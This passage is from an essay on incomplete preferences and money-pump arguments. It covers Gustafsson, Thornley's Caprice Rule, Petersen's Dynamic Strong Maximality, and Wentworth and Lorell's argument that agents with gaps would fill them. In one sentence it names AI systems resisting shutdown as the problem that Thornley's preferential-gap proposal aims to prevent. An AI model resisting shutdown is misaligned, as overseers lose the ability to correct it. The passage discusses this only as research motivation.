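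The drawback is that one of the innocent-looking steps in the derivation must fail, most plausibly the fifth. Mira values each half of the improved die roll exactly as much as the corresponding prize in the Hard Game, but she isn't indifferent between the two gambles. Nobody has a good explanation of why. The usual defence of violating independence, that people may reasonably dislike risk, doesn't help here, because most of its supporters accept that people may also be neutral about risk, as she is. She also can't use the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which would have let her compare gambles conveniently by checking each function in a set.

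Finally, she could complete her preferences. With a single exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks, she can satisfy all the principles at once. At one matchstick per marble, for instance, each prize in the Hard Game is a net gain of two, so she prefers both prizes, and the game itself, to what she has. But the puzzle is weaker than it looks as an argument that rationality requires completeness. Suppose she knows that neither prize is better for her than what she has, nor equally good. Requiring completeness would then mean telling her to form a preference that nothing about the prizes supports.

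Lederman takes the puzzle as only weak evidence for completeness. Comparing outcomes may be simpler than comparing gambles on them. We can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more even when we struggle to tell which of two casino bets is, and that difficulty gives us no reason to doubt our comparison of the bundles. The puzzle also doesn't show that Mira loses anything by her own standards. If she plays the Hard Game, she ends up with something she doesn't rank below what she had, and if she declines, she keeps something she doesn't rank below either prize.

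## Three options and two choices: can an agent with gaps be exploited?

If Mira or the woman with the egg never takes one option when she prefers another on offer, she can't do badly by her own standards in a single choice, but she can over two. A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent to end up with something worse than it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that the preferences behind such losses are irrational.

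Suppose the woman already owns the egg. From here on, A is the egg, B is the album, and each minus sign is a dollar that she has paid, so A− is the egg less a dollar. She prefers A to A−, and she has a preferential gap between B and each of them. She will get two offers, and she knows about both in advance:

1. She can keep A or swap it for B.
2. If she swaps, she can then keep B or swap it for A−.

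She may make the first swap because she doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she makes both, she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this the single-souring money pump. A souring is a version of an option that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same.

Her preferences allow this loss but don't require it, so the pump is non-forcing. She could just as well have kept the egg at the first offer or the album at the second. If she tossed a fair coin each time, she would lose the dollar a quarter of the time. As Gustafsson points out, the pump is therefore a poor way to make money, because whoever runs it may end up only swapping an album for an egg.

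Cyclic preferences are more dangerous. Gustafsson imagines a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship on $5,000 to an associate professorship on $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship on $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor is back on the original contract and $60 poorer.

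A professor who foresees all three offers can stop after the first change, but the dean can rearrange the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let the professor stay a full professor. If the professor refuses, the dean offers the associate post in exchange for the full professorship, and if the professor refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor would accept the last offer, so refusing the second means becoming an assistant professor. The professor prefers being an associate professor to that, and so would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means becoming an associate professor, and the professor prefers to pay $20 and stay a full professor. This pump is forcing because a strict preference settles every step.

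### A missed gain

In a second tree, the woman again owns A and can swap it for B. This time, if she does, she can then swap B for A+, which is the egg plus a dollar. She prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them.

Since she doesn't prefer B to A, she may keep the egg at the first offer. She then never gets the second offer, and she ends with A when she could have had A+. She loses no money, but her plan is still dominated. As before, her preferences don't require the mistake, because they also allow her to swap the egg for the album and then the album for A+.

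In the souring tree, she can still avoid the loss at the second offer by keeping the album. In this single-sweetening tree, the first choice is already the mistake, so she can avoid it only by looking ahead.

### Three ways to choose in sequence

A myopic agent treats each offer as if it were the only one. An agent that reasons backwards predicts its last choice, uses that prediction to make the choice before it, and so on back to the first. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it.

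Reasoning backwards is harder for an agent with gaps, because its preferences don't always determine what it would choose at the end. Gustafsson suggests a rule of precaution: the agent should not pick an option that might turn out worse than the alternative if the alternative carries no such risk. In the souring tree, giving up the egg might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything the woman prefers to A, so she should keep the egg. In the sweetening tree, giving up the egg might lead to A+ and can't lead to anything worse than A, so she should swap.

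The table lists everything each agent might end up with.

| | Souring tree: A, or else B or A− | Sweetening tree: A, or else B or A+ |
|---|---|---|
| **Myopic** | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| **Cautious backward reasoning** | A | B or A+ |
| **Resolute** | A or B | B or A+ |

The myopic agent can go wrong in both trees. The cautious agent never does, but its caution prevents it from getting the album in the first tree, where the album would have been a good result. The resolute agent rules out only the dominated plans.

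### A tree in which looking ahead backfires

Caution works in both small trees, but Gustafsson built a larger one in which it works against the agent. The woman owns the egg and will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the sequence, and if she turns down all four, she keeps A.

| Offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| **1. Pay $1 and keep the egg** | A− |
| **2. Pay $2 and keep the egg** | A−− |
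| **3. Swap the egg for the album** | B |
| **4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1** | B− |

She prefers to pay less, but she has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album. She reasons backwards:

- **Offer 4.** She has no preference between A and B−, so she might choose either.
- **Offer 3.** Declining might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. Caution tells her to accept B.
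- **Offer 2.** Declining therefore means getting B. She has no preference between B and A−−, so she might choose either.
- **Offer 1.** Declining might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which she doesn't prefer to A−. Caution tells her to accept A−.

So she pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept by saying no four times. The pump is forcing for an agent that reasons this way. If her gaps are wide enough, the exploiter can add more rounds before these four and extract a large sum.

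The other two agents never accept the first offer. A myopic agent refuses to pay because it compares A with A−. It also refuses the second offer, but may then turn down B and accept B−, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had taken the album when it first could. A resolute agent ends with A or B.

Backward reasoning can also fail for agents that have no gaps. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes someone who ranks every bet but dislikes unknown odds. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The person can immediately take a bet that wins if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The bet pays 100 with a probability of exactly one third, plus a small bonus whatever happens.

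Alternatively, the person can wait for the coin toss and then bet on black after heads or yellow after tails. This plan wins in the same cases and earns double the bonus. But once the coin has landed, the chance of black or yellow is unknown, and the person would rather bet on red with no bonus. Foreseeing this, the person takes the first bet and loses half the bonus for certain. Jaffray recommends resolute choice as the remedy.

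### Gustafsson's case against gaps

Gustafsson concludes from the four-offer tree that having a preferential gap is irrational. The argument depends on the rule of precaution, or at least on the claim that the woman must keep the egg in the single-souring tree. He derives that claim from four premises:

- If she knows which offers are coming, swapping A for B and then B for A− is an irrational sequence of choices.
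- If a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. He calls this decision-tree separability, and it resembles Hammond's condition that an agent treat each choice as if the tree had started there.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

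Suppose she makes both swaps. The third premise implies that the second swap was not irrational, because only B and A− were left and she preferred neither. So the first swap must have been the irrational one. The fourth premise implies that it would have been just as irrational if she had then kept the album, so she must never make the first swap.

Getting from there to completeness takes a few more assumptions. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could keep for free. Another is that if an agent still has no preference between two options after one is made slightly worse, it would also have none if the other were made slightly worse instead. The argument needs this because the four-offer tree takes a dollar off both the egg and the album. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation,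 even if the agent never meets an exploiter, so that being rational doesn't depend on luck.

The woman might have a firm habit of keeping the album whenever someone offers her A− for it. If she is certain of this, giving up the egg looks safe. Gustafsson answers that his premises are not about what she expects herself to do, so her certainty can't weaken them. But her certainty does give her a reason to doubt the first premise. Suppose that, against all her past experience, she takes A− this time. The error was in her prediction of her own behaviour, and it seems harsh to call her first swap irrational when she had excellent evidence that it was safe.

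For Gustafsson, a person has complete preferences if she is disposed to reach a ranking of any two options when she compares them. She doesn't need to have every ranking stored in her mind, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. She has a gap only if she would compare two options and still rank neither at least as high as the other, so never having thought about them is not enough.

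### What the other axioms owe to completeness

Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. All three depend on his earlier argument for completeness, because an agent can otherwise violate each axiom by having a gap where the axiom requires a preference.

An agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z can violate transitivity in two ways. If it strictly prefers Z to X, a money pump can exploit it, since small payments turn its preferences into a strict cycle like the professor's. If it instead has a gap between X and Z, it has no cycle, and only the argument for completeness counts against it. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, had already distinguished incomplete from indeterminate preferences as readings of cases like Raz's lawyer and clarinettist.

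An agent violates independence if it prefers X to Y but prefers a lottery between Y and Z to the corresponding lottery between X and Z. Suppose it starts with the Y lottery, and an exploiter offers to leave it alone for a small fee. If it refuses and the lottery yields Y, the exploiter will offer X in exchange, and the agent will accept. Refusing to pay is therefore equivalent to having the X lottery, which the agent likes less than the Y lottery minus the fee. So it pays, although it could have kept the Y lottery for free by declining both offers.

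This pump works whether or not the agent's preferences are complete, and so does a similar one against Allais's preferences. Neither works against an agent that prefers X to Y but has a gap between the two lotteries. Similarly, if Mira gives up independence to avoid having to prefer the Hard Game, she may have a gap between two gambles whose parts she values equally, and no pump that doesn't assume completeness works against her.

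The argument for continuity relies on completeness both directly and through its use of transitivity and independence. Without completeness, the money-pump arguments support two weaker requirements. An agent must not have a cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, and if it prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option must not reverse that preference. The woman with the egg can meet both requirements without ranking the egg against the album.

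### Never take less than you turned down

Thornley argues that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid all money pumps for completeness by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. This policy is known as the Caprice Rule.

In the single-souring tree, a woman who follows the policy can swap the egg for the album, but she won't take A− after turning down A. In the four-offer tree, she declines to pay a dollar and then can't agree to pay two. If she turns down B, she can't take B−, so she keeps A. She foresees this, so caution no longer gives her a reason to pay at the start. Declining the first offer can lead only to A, which she prefers to A−, or to B, which she doesn't rank below A−.

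Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent can either take X now or go on to choose between Y and Z.

1. If it preferred X to both Y and Z, it would foresee this and take X. So if it goes on, there is at least one of the two that it doesn't like less than X.
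2. Suppose it prefers X to Y. The policy then rules out Y, and it must take Z.
3. Taking Z goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z.
4. But if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then by transitivity it prefers X to Z.
5. It would then prefer X to both, which step 1 has ruled out.

The same reasoning applies to longer trees. If the policy rules out an option, then by transitivity it also rules out anything the agent likes less. So as long as the policy leaves the agent something to choose, none of the remaining options is worse than one it has ruled out.

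All three assumptions are reasonable here. If an agent loses money because it did not know what was coming, or could not work out what it would do, we can blame its ignorance or its poor reasoning rather than its gaps.

The policy doesn't prevent the missed gain. In the sweetening tree, the woman has turned nothing down when she gets the first offer, so the policy lets her keep A and miss A+. To avoid that, she also needs a rule that looks ahead.

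### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, combines looking back and looking ahead in one rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans it can still carry out and applies two tests:

- The plan must be acceptable now, given the other plans that are still open.
- No plan that was open earlier may have been strictly better than it.

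In the sweetening tree, the first test rules out keeping A, because the plan that ends with A+ is better. In the souring tree, if the woman has given up the egg, A− passes the first test because she doesn't prefer B to it, but fails the second because she could have kept A. The second test is only a tie-breaker among plans that have passed the first, so it never makes her choose something she likes less than another option she still has.

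Petersen decides which plans are acceptable using a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley called strong maximality. The agent first removes every option that it likes less than another, then any option that it regards as equal to one it has removed. The second step matters only when preferences are not fully transitive. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, but has a gap between X and Z. It removes Y because it prefers X, and then Z because it regards Z as equal to Y.

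Instead of transitivity, Petersen assumes that the agent has no cycle of weak preferences containing a strict one, a requirement that the pumps support without assuming completeness. The agent's preferences have a transitive completion exactly when this condition holds. He also assumes that decision trees are finite and that the agent's beliefs are precise. When chance is involved, he represents the agent's preferences by a set of value functions.

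He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also avoids non-forcing pumps, including missed gains. His propositions cover four ways of choosing in sequence. The new one is naive choice, in which the agent picks a plan that currently looks good and takes the first step, without asking whether it will keep to the plan later.

| | No chance events | Chance events |
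|---|---|---|
| **Myopic, with strong maximality** | unexploitable | no result |
| **Naive, with the dynamic rule** | opportunistic | plans stay consistent, if later plans don't affect earlier probabilities |
| **Backward reasoning, with the dynamic rule** | opportunistic | plans stay consistent, even if later plans affect earlier probabilities |
| **Resolute** | opportunistic | never follows a plan that was dominated at the start |

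The four-offer tree forces an agent to pay only if it reasons backwards with caution. If the woman is myopic and considers one offer at a time, a strict preference never leads her to pay.

For an agent's plans to stay consistent, any plan it accepts now must remain acceptable later, and it must never come to accept a continuation it would have rejected earlier. Petersen proves that naive choice meets both requirements when chance is involved, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition fails if, for example, a predictor decides what to put in a box based on what it expects the agent to do after seeing the contents. Backward reasoning with the dynamic rule handles such cases too.

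Backward reasoning without the dynamic rule can still lead an agent to a dominated plan. Petersen considers a refinement in which an agent that might choose either of two options works out what would follow from each and picks the result it likes best. Even this doesn't rule out dominated plans, because the agent makes its comparisons locally.

Suppose an agent prefers Z to Y and Y to X but has a gap between Z and X, so its preferences aren't transitive. It can take X now or choose between Y and Z later. It knows it would choose Z later, and it doesn't prefer Z to X, so it may take X now. It would then end up with X when it could have had Y, which it prefers. The dynamic rule prevents this by comparing X with every plan available at the start, including the plan that ends with Y.

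These results are unsurprising when there are no chance events, as Petersen says of naive choice, because the rule forbids dominated plans. He also proves that such a rule is consistent with the agent's preferences throughout and still works when there are chance events. One such rule is enough to refute the claim that any agent with a gap must be liable to pursue dominated strategies.

### Is it irrational to care about past offers?

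Gustafsson discusses policies like Thornley's as forms of resolute choice, and objects that they make present choices depend on past ones. Suppose the woman has turned down B and reaches the fourth offer, where she can keep A or take B−. She prefers neither. At the start, she had a good reason not to aim for B−, because she could have had B instead. But B is no longer available, so Gustafsson thinks its loss is irrelevant to her choice now and sees nothing irrational in taking B−.

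He agrees that his pump would fail if rationality required an agent to stick to its plan whenever it doesn't prefer to depart from it, but he denies that rationality requires this. If taking B− is permissible, the agent has to allow for the chance that it will take B−, and caution then leads it back to paying the dollar.

Other kinds of resolute agent are easier to criticise. Some would carry out a plan even when they prefer to do something else, which Gustafsson regards as plainly irrational. Thornley proves that his policy never requires an agent to do this. An agent might instead revise its preferences to fit its plan, but if it has to fill its gaps to escape the pump, the original gaps still look irrational. The question of trammelling is whether Thornley's policy amounts to filling the gaps.

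An agent could also treat its history as part of the outcome. The woman might regard "A− when I could have had A" as worse than plain A−, and so worse than B. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about such a difference for its own sake, and that outcomes count as distinct only if it can be rational not to be indifferent between them. Some limit of this kind is necessary. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. If every difference counts, this agent could be maximising expected utility, because it may value an apple at the third moment more than a carrot then.

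The dispute about rationality is over separability. On Gustafsson's view, it is irrational to give up A and end with A−, but having given up A is no reason to refuse A− when the second offer comes. He blames only the first swap. Someone who thinks the second swap is the mistake, because it leaves the woman worse off than she was at the start, will reject separability and won't be persuaded by the four-offer tree.

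Who is right matters much less for predictions about artificial agents. Thornley argues that such an agent only has to be able to follow the policy, whether or not rationality requires it. To follow it, the agent must remember the options it has turned down and compare new ones with them. Gustafsson objects that people who claim to be bound by a plan can still depart from it, and that binding oneself would be an extra option at the start, which an exploiter could make expensive. Neither objection applies to a system whose designers built in the policy before it received any offers.

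An agent that can follow a policy may still not do so. Jaffray asks why an agent's later selves should cooperate with its earlier ones, and answers that they share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. He also warns that comparing every possible plan at the start may be computationally infeasible, even for medium-sized problems.

He also considers a lighter commitment, under which each later self makes only choices that belong to at least one undominated plan. This protects the agent from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. But the agent can still end up with a dominated plan, because choices from different undominated plans may not combine into an undominated one.

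### Would artificial agents avoid exploitation?

The coherence argument also assumes that sufficiently capable agents don't pursue dominated strategies. Bales doubts that AI systems as capable as humans would avoid every kind of exploitation. Developers and market competition will push these systems to become more competent, but immunity to money pumps may not be worth what it takes to achieve.

The benefits are limited because a pump does no harm until somebody uses it. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to make the right offers. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for instance, the exploiter needs access to some. An exploiter who has all this can often find an easier method, such as lying, making threats, or trading on a better understanding of the market, which also works on agents with coherent preferences.

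One drawback is that developers spend effort they could have used elsewhere, such as on making the system better at financial reasoning. Always acting as an expected utility maximiser is also computationally intractable if the agent represents the world in fine enough detail.

An AI system that helps to design its successor may have a reason to leave the successor exploitable. Suppose the system prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. To give the successor transitive preferences, the system might have to make it prefer X to Z. The successor would then pay to get X instead of Z, which the original system would see as paying to make things worse.

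Bales also points to successful institutions that are exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If one member ranks three options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Z, X, Y, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face strong competitive pressure, yet they keep voting this way, presumably because the cycles rarely hurt them or because majority voting has other advantages.

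He ends with the weaker prediction that AI systems will be closer to unexploitable than they otherwise would be, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. That seems right, but it gives little reason to expect complete preferences. In the trees above, an agent that looks ahead and remembers what it has turned down is as safe from loss as one that has ranked every option. Pressure to avoid exploitation could therefore produce either kind of agent, unless filling the gaps in advance has some further advantage.

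## Two people choosing a pizza: would an agent with gaps choose to fill them?

John Wentworth used to think that an agent was no worse off for having gaps in its preferences. He later believed that an agent with gaps would often do better by its own standards if it filled them.

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese and likes a pizza with both best. It won't swap a pizza with only one of these toppings for a pizza with only the other, which is the same pattern as the garden and the piano. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member cared only about getting pepperoni, the other only about getting mushrooms, and either could veto a swap.

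No money pump works on such a committee. Every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off, so no series of swaps can leave it with a worse version of what it started with. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any agent with acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. Each member is like one of the utility functions in Dubra and colleagues' theorem, and the vetoes add the rule that the agent gives up what it has only if no member objects. Wentworth left open whether the result extends to choices under risk.

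Under this rule, what an agent accepts depends on its history. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the trades accepted depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. An outsider looking only at prices can't see this. Competition should eliminate markets that hand out free money, but he saw no reason for it to eliminate those whose choices depend on their past. He suspected people work similarly. In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo and value things more once they own them.

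### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that a committee with vetoes can't lose money, but objected that it will pass up sure gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) retells their argument. A market of Alice and Bob gets two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice vetoes it. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob vetoes it. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and could have given one to Bob, leaving each of them a pepper better off.

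Wentworth pointed out that this requires a side deal. Soares expected people who wanted peppers to find a way to make such a deal, but he also argued that they could often gain without one. Suppose the market will get one offer. The offer is equally likely to give Alice $1,000,000 and cost Bob $1 or to do the reverse. Even if they can't pay each other, both gain on average by agreeing in advance to accept whichever offer comes. Soares granted that their utility functions don't settle how to divide such gains, so they also need some shared idea of what is fair.

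This shifted Wentworth's view, but he still thought that committees described most real systems better. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, won't start trading with each other over energy. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding losses, but he expected very powerful AI systems to do both.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth returned to the question when Thornley proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw the 2019 view and turn Soares's objection into a general argument. Their example has two people, John and David, sharing a pizza. Their utilities for the toppings are:

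| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese** | 0 | 0 |
| **Mushroom** | 1 | 2 |
| **Pepperoni** | 2 | 3 |
| **Anchovy** | 3 | 1 |
| **Sausage** | 4 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to swap their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and either can veto a swap. They agree on eight of the ten pairs of toppings, but David prefers anchovy to both mushroom and pepperoni, while John prefers both to anchovy. So John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

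They can do better with a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, the same ranking we get by adding their utilities.

The contract might still be unfair to David. Suppose they start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. Their chances of ending up with each topping, in per cent, are then:

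| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.8 | 10.4 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 48.8 |
| **Only John gives up his veto** | 0.8 | 5.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 48.8 |
| **Both give up their vetoes** | 0.8 | 5.6 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 48.8 |
| **John does, and David does with probability 7/9** | 0.8 | 5.6 | 16.8 | 28.0 | 48.8 |

If both give up their vetoes for certain, the chance of anchovy falls by 1.6 percentage points. With the utilities above, David still gains overall. But if he loved anchovy and hardly cared about the difference between pepperoni and mushroom, he would lose.

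Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. In the last row, John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw at the signing decides whether David gives up his. The chance of anchovy is then exactly what it was without a contract, and 4.8 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain however strongly either feels about anchovy.

### Strong incompleteness

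The trick relies on a pattern that Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness. An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if there are three options X, Y and Z such that it prefers Y to X and has no preference between Z and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, and so do the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album. The proof has two parts. The first shows that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always improve its prospects by randomly filling gaps:

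1. Let the agent adopt a preference for Z over X with probability q, and a preference for Y over Z with probability r.
2. Raising q makes the agent end up with Z more often, and raising r makes it end up with Z less often. Both effects are continuous.
3. Set q and r to 1. If Z is now rarer than it was originally, keep q at 1 and lower r until Z is as common as before. If Z is now more common, keep r at 1 and lower q instead. The intermediate value theorem guarantees that a suitable value exists.
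4. The agent now ends up with Z as often as it did originally, so the net effect is to move some probability from X to Y, which it prefers.

In the pizza example, q is the chance that John gives up his veto and r is the chance that David does. The fourth step is simple there because the contract doesn't affect how often they get sausage or cheese. In general, moving probability from X to Y could also change which later offers the agent accepts. Wentworth and Lorell expect those changes to be improvements too, if we value each option partly for what it could lead to.

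The second part shows that if an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function fits them. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and X′ but prefers X to Y. It must have a preference between X′ and Y, because otherwise X, X′ and Y would form the forbidden pattern. It can't prefer Y to X′, because by transitivity it would then prefer X to X′. So it prefers X′ to Y. We can therefore group options between which the agent has no preference, and it will rank any two groups consistently. We can then number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

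This also explains why the randomised contract leaves no troublesome gap when David keeps his veto. John and David then have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni but prefer both to mushroom, so anchovy and pepperoni can have the same utility.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. An agent that has them can gain by making a commitment or modifying itself, and it stops gaining only when a utility function fits its preferences. They add that if real markets have such gaps, someone could make money by arranging the contracts. But the utility function in the proof only ranks outcomes. To get expected utility, the committee would also have to rank lotteries and satisfy independence and continuity.

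### What the contract requires

The argument assumes that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd for a single agent. They suggest that it fits cases in which something else shapes an agent's preferences beforehand, such as a designer, evolution or AI training.

If John and David instead looked ahead throughout, and plenty of vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom ones, both would value a mushroom pizza for what it could get them. That value would fall as time ran out or if they learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. A fixed ranking of toppings would no longer be enough, so they would need to commit to a policy that changes with the circumstances. But then it is less clear that their preferences have become complete. The policy ranks pizzas by how useful they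 are given the offers John and David expect, and they would agree on a different ranking if those expectations changed. John would still like mushroom more than anchovy, and David would still disagree.

They also need to agree about which offers are likely. If David expects many more offers of pepperoni than John does, he will expect to lose anchovy more often if he gives up his veto, and there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might then make a deal possible. If nobody ever offers pepperoni to people who have anchovy, David's veto is worthless and he has nothing to trade for John's.

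### Thornley's reply

The most important assumption is that John and David veto any swap that either of them dislikes at the time. In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley points out that an agent with gaps could follow the Caprice Rule instead. If it knows that anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it accepts the anchovy and never gets stuck with mushroom, so it gets the improvement that the contract was supposed to bring without needing the contract.

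An agent that doesn't look ahead can still miss out on the pepperoni pizza, but Thornley doubts that this would lead it to change its preferences. It is like someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket and never learns that the ticket would have won. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by filling the gaps in its preferences. But the coherence argument was supposed to show that capable agents would fill their own gaps, and this doesn't show that.

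Even a far-sighted designer can't always help. Let A again be the egg and B the album, with a plus sign for an added dollar. The designer expects a short-sighted agent to face one of two decision trees, each with probability 0.5:

- It chooses between A and B, and if it takes B, it can then swap B for A+.
- It chooses between A and B, and if it takes A, it can then swap A for B+.

The agent makes a mistake if it takes A in the first tree or B in the second, because it could have had the same thing with a dollar added. If it takes A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is

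0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Committing the agent to one of the two items changes p but not the result. If the first tree had a probability of 0.6, always taking B would reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.4. To reduce that chance further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead could avoid the mistake without filling its gaps.

The sum is correct, but it covers only mistakes at the first choice, and filling the gaps can also improve the second. Suppose the agent chooses at random whenever it has a gap. It ends up with A and B 37.5 per cent of the time each, and with A+ and B+ 12.5 per cent of the time each. If the designer makes it indifferent between A and B, it will still choose at random between them, but it will always take the extra dollar at the second choice, so it will end up with each of the four prizes 25 per cent of the time. Its chance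 of a mistake at the first choice is still 0.5, but some probability has moved from each prize to the same prize with a dollar added, which is the kind of improvement Wentworth and Lorell had in mind.

### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

Wentworth replied to Thornley that looking ahead isn't enough, because real agents rarely know which trades they will get. When John and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Wentworth thought small decision trees make gaps look safer than they are, by implicitly giving most trades no chance of happening.

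Thornley answered that the Caprice Rule extends to uncertain offers. Suppose the woman has the egg (A) and can swap it for the album (B). Someone may then offer her A+ for the album, with a probability of 50 per cent. If she plans to accept that offer, swapping gives her an even chance of A+ or B. If she prefers this lottery to keeping A, the rule requires her to swap. If she has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

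This protects her from dominated plans, but she can still lose out if she chooses among the remaining plans at random. She can keep the egg, swap it and keep the album whatever happens, or swap it and accept A+ if the offer comes. With her usual utility functions, none of these plans dominates another. If she picks one with equal odds, she gets the egg a third of the time, the album half the time and the egg with a dollar a sixth of the time. If she always followed the third plan, she would still get the album half the time, but she would get the egg with a dollar the other half. So she gains by committing to the third plan, which fits the complete ranking A+ ≻ B ≻ A.

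Wentworth's worry is therefore sound for a far-sighted agent that settles its gaps by picking a plan at random. But the woman can avoid the problem without filling her gaps. She could treat picking at random as one more plan and reject it because the third plan is better, or she could keep the egg every time. Either way, she has to choose a plan that covers everything that might happen and stick to it, which may make her look very much like an agent with complete preferences.

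### Trammelling

Under the Caprice Rule, each option an agent turns down can rule out others later, as giving up A rules out A− for the woman. Trammelling happens when these restrictions lead an agent with gaps to behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts that the Caprice Rule has this effect but notes that the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

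*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality is not trammelled if it knows its decision tree. In a part of the argument written with Eric Chen, Petersen distinguishes the plans that are permissible for an agent from the one it happens to choose. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in the opposite direction. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but both were permissible when it set off. Similarly, the woman may plan to end with A or with B. If she gives up A and then refuses A−, she is carrying out the second plan, and both plans were still permissible at the start. The same is true if chance affects which offers she gets, because her plan already covers each possibility.

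Future options the agent has never considered are harder to deal with, because no plan covers them. Petersen proves that if a tree turns out to be larger than the agent thought but contains no new outcomes, the agent can still choose among the originally permissible outcomes. But new outcomes can cause some trammelling. Suppose the woman chooses B over A, thinking this is her last choice, and someone unexpectedly offers her A−. She must refuse, because she knows she could have had A.

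This trammelling is limited. Petersen divides outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. However the tree grows, the agent's choice stays open among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. If every version of the egg is in one class and every version of the album is in another, the agent can still choose freely between the best egg and the best album. The proofs for unforeseen options do not cover chance events.

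The bound also requires comparability to be transitive, which excludes many ordinary gaps. John and David can compare mushroom with sausage and sausage with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy, so their preferences don't meet this requirement. The woman's probably don't either, because she would prefer the egg with a million dollars to both the egg and the album, but can't compare the egg with the album. The bound therefore applies only to agents whose gaps remain however much we improve one option.

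### What counts as completed preferences

Wentworth objected that Petersen had avoided the problem only by how he defined it. In his view, an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality somehow picks one of its permissible plans at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. If we care about what the agent does, it helps little that it could have picked another plan.

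Petersen counts an agent's preferences as more complete only if repeated choice has made fewer options permissible. Wentworth came to test for gaps by looking at what the agent will spend resources on. A gap remains between the egg and the album if the agent won't spend resources to swap either for the other, but will spend them to get a better egg or a better album. If its behaviour no longer shows this pattern, he counts the gap as gone.

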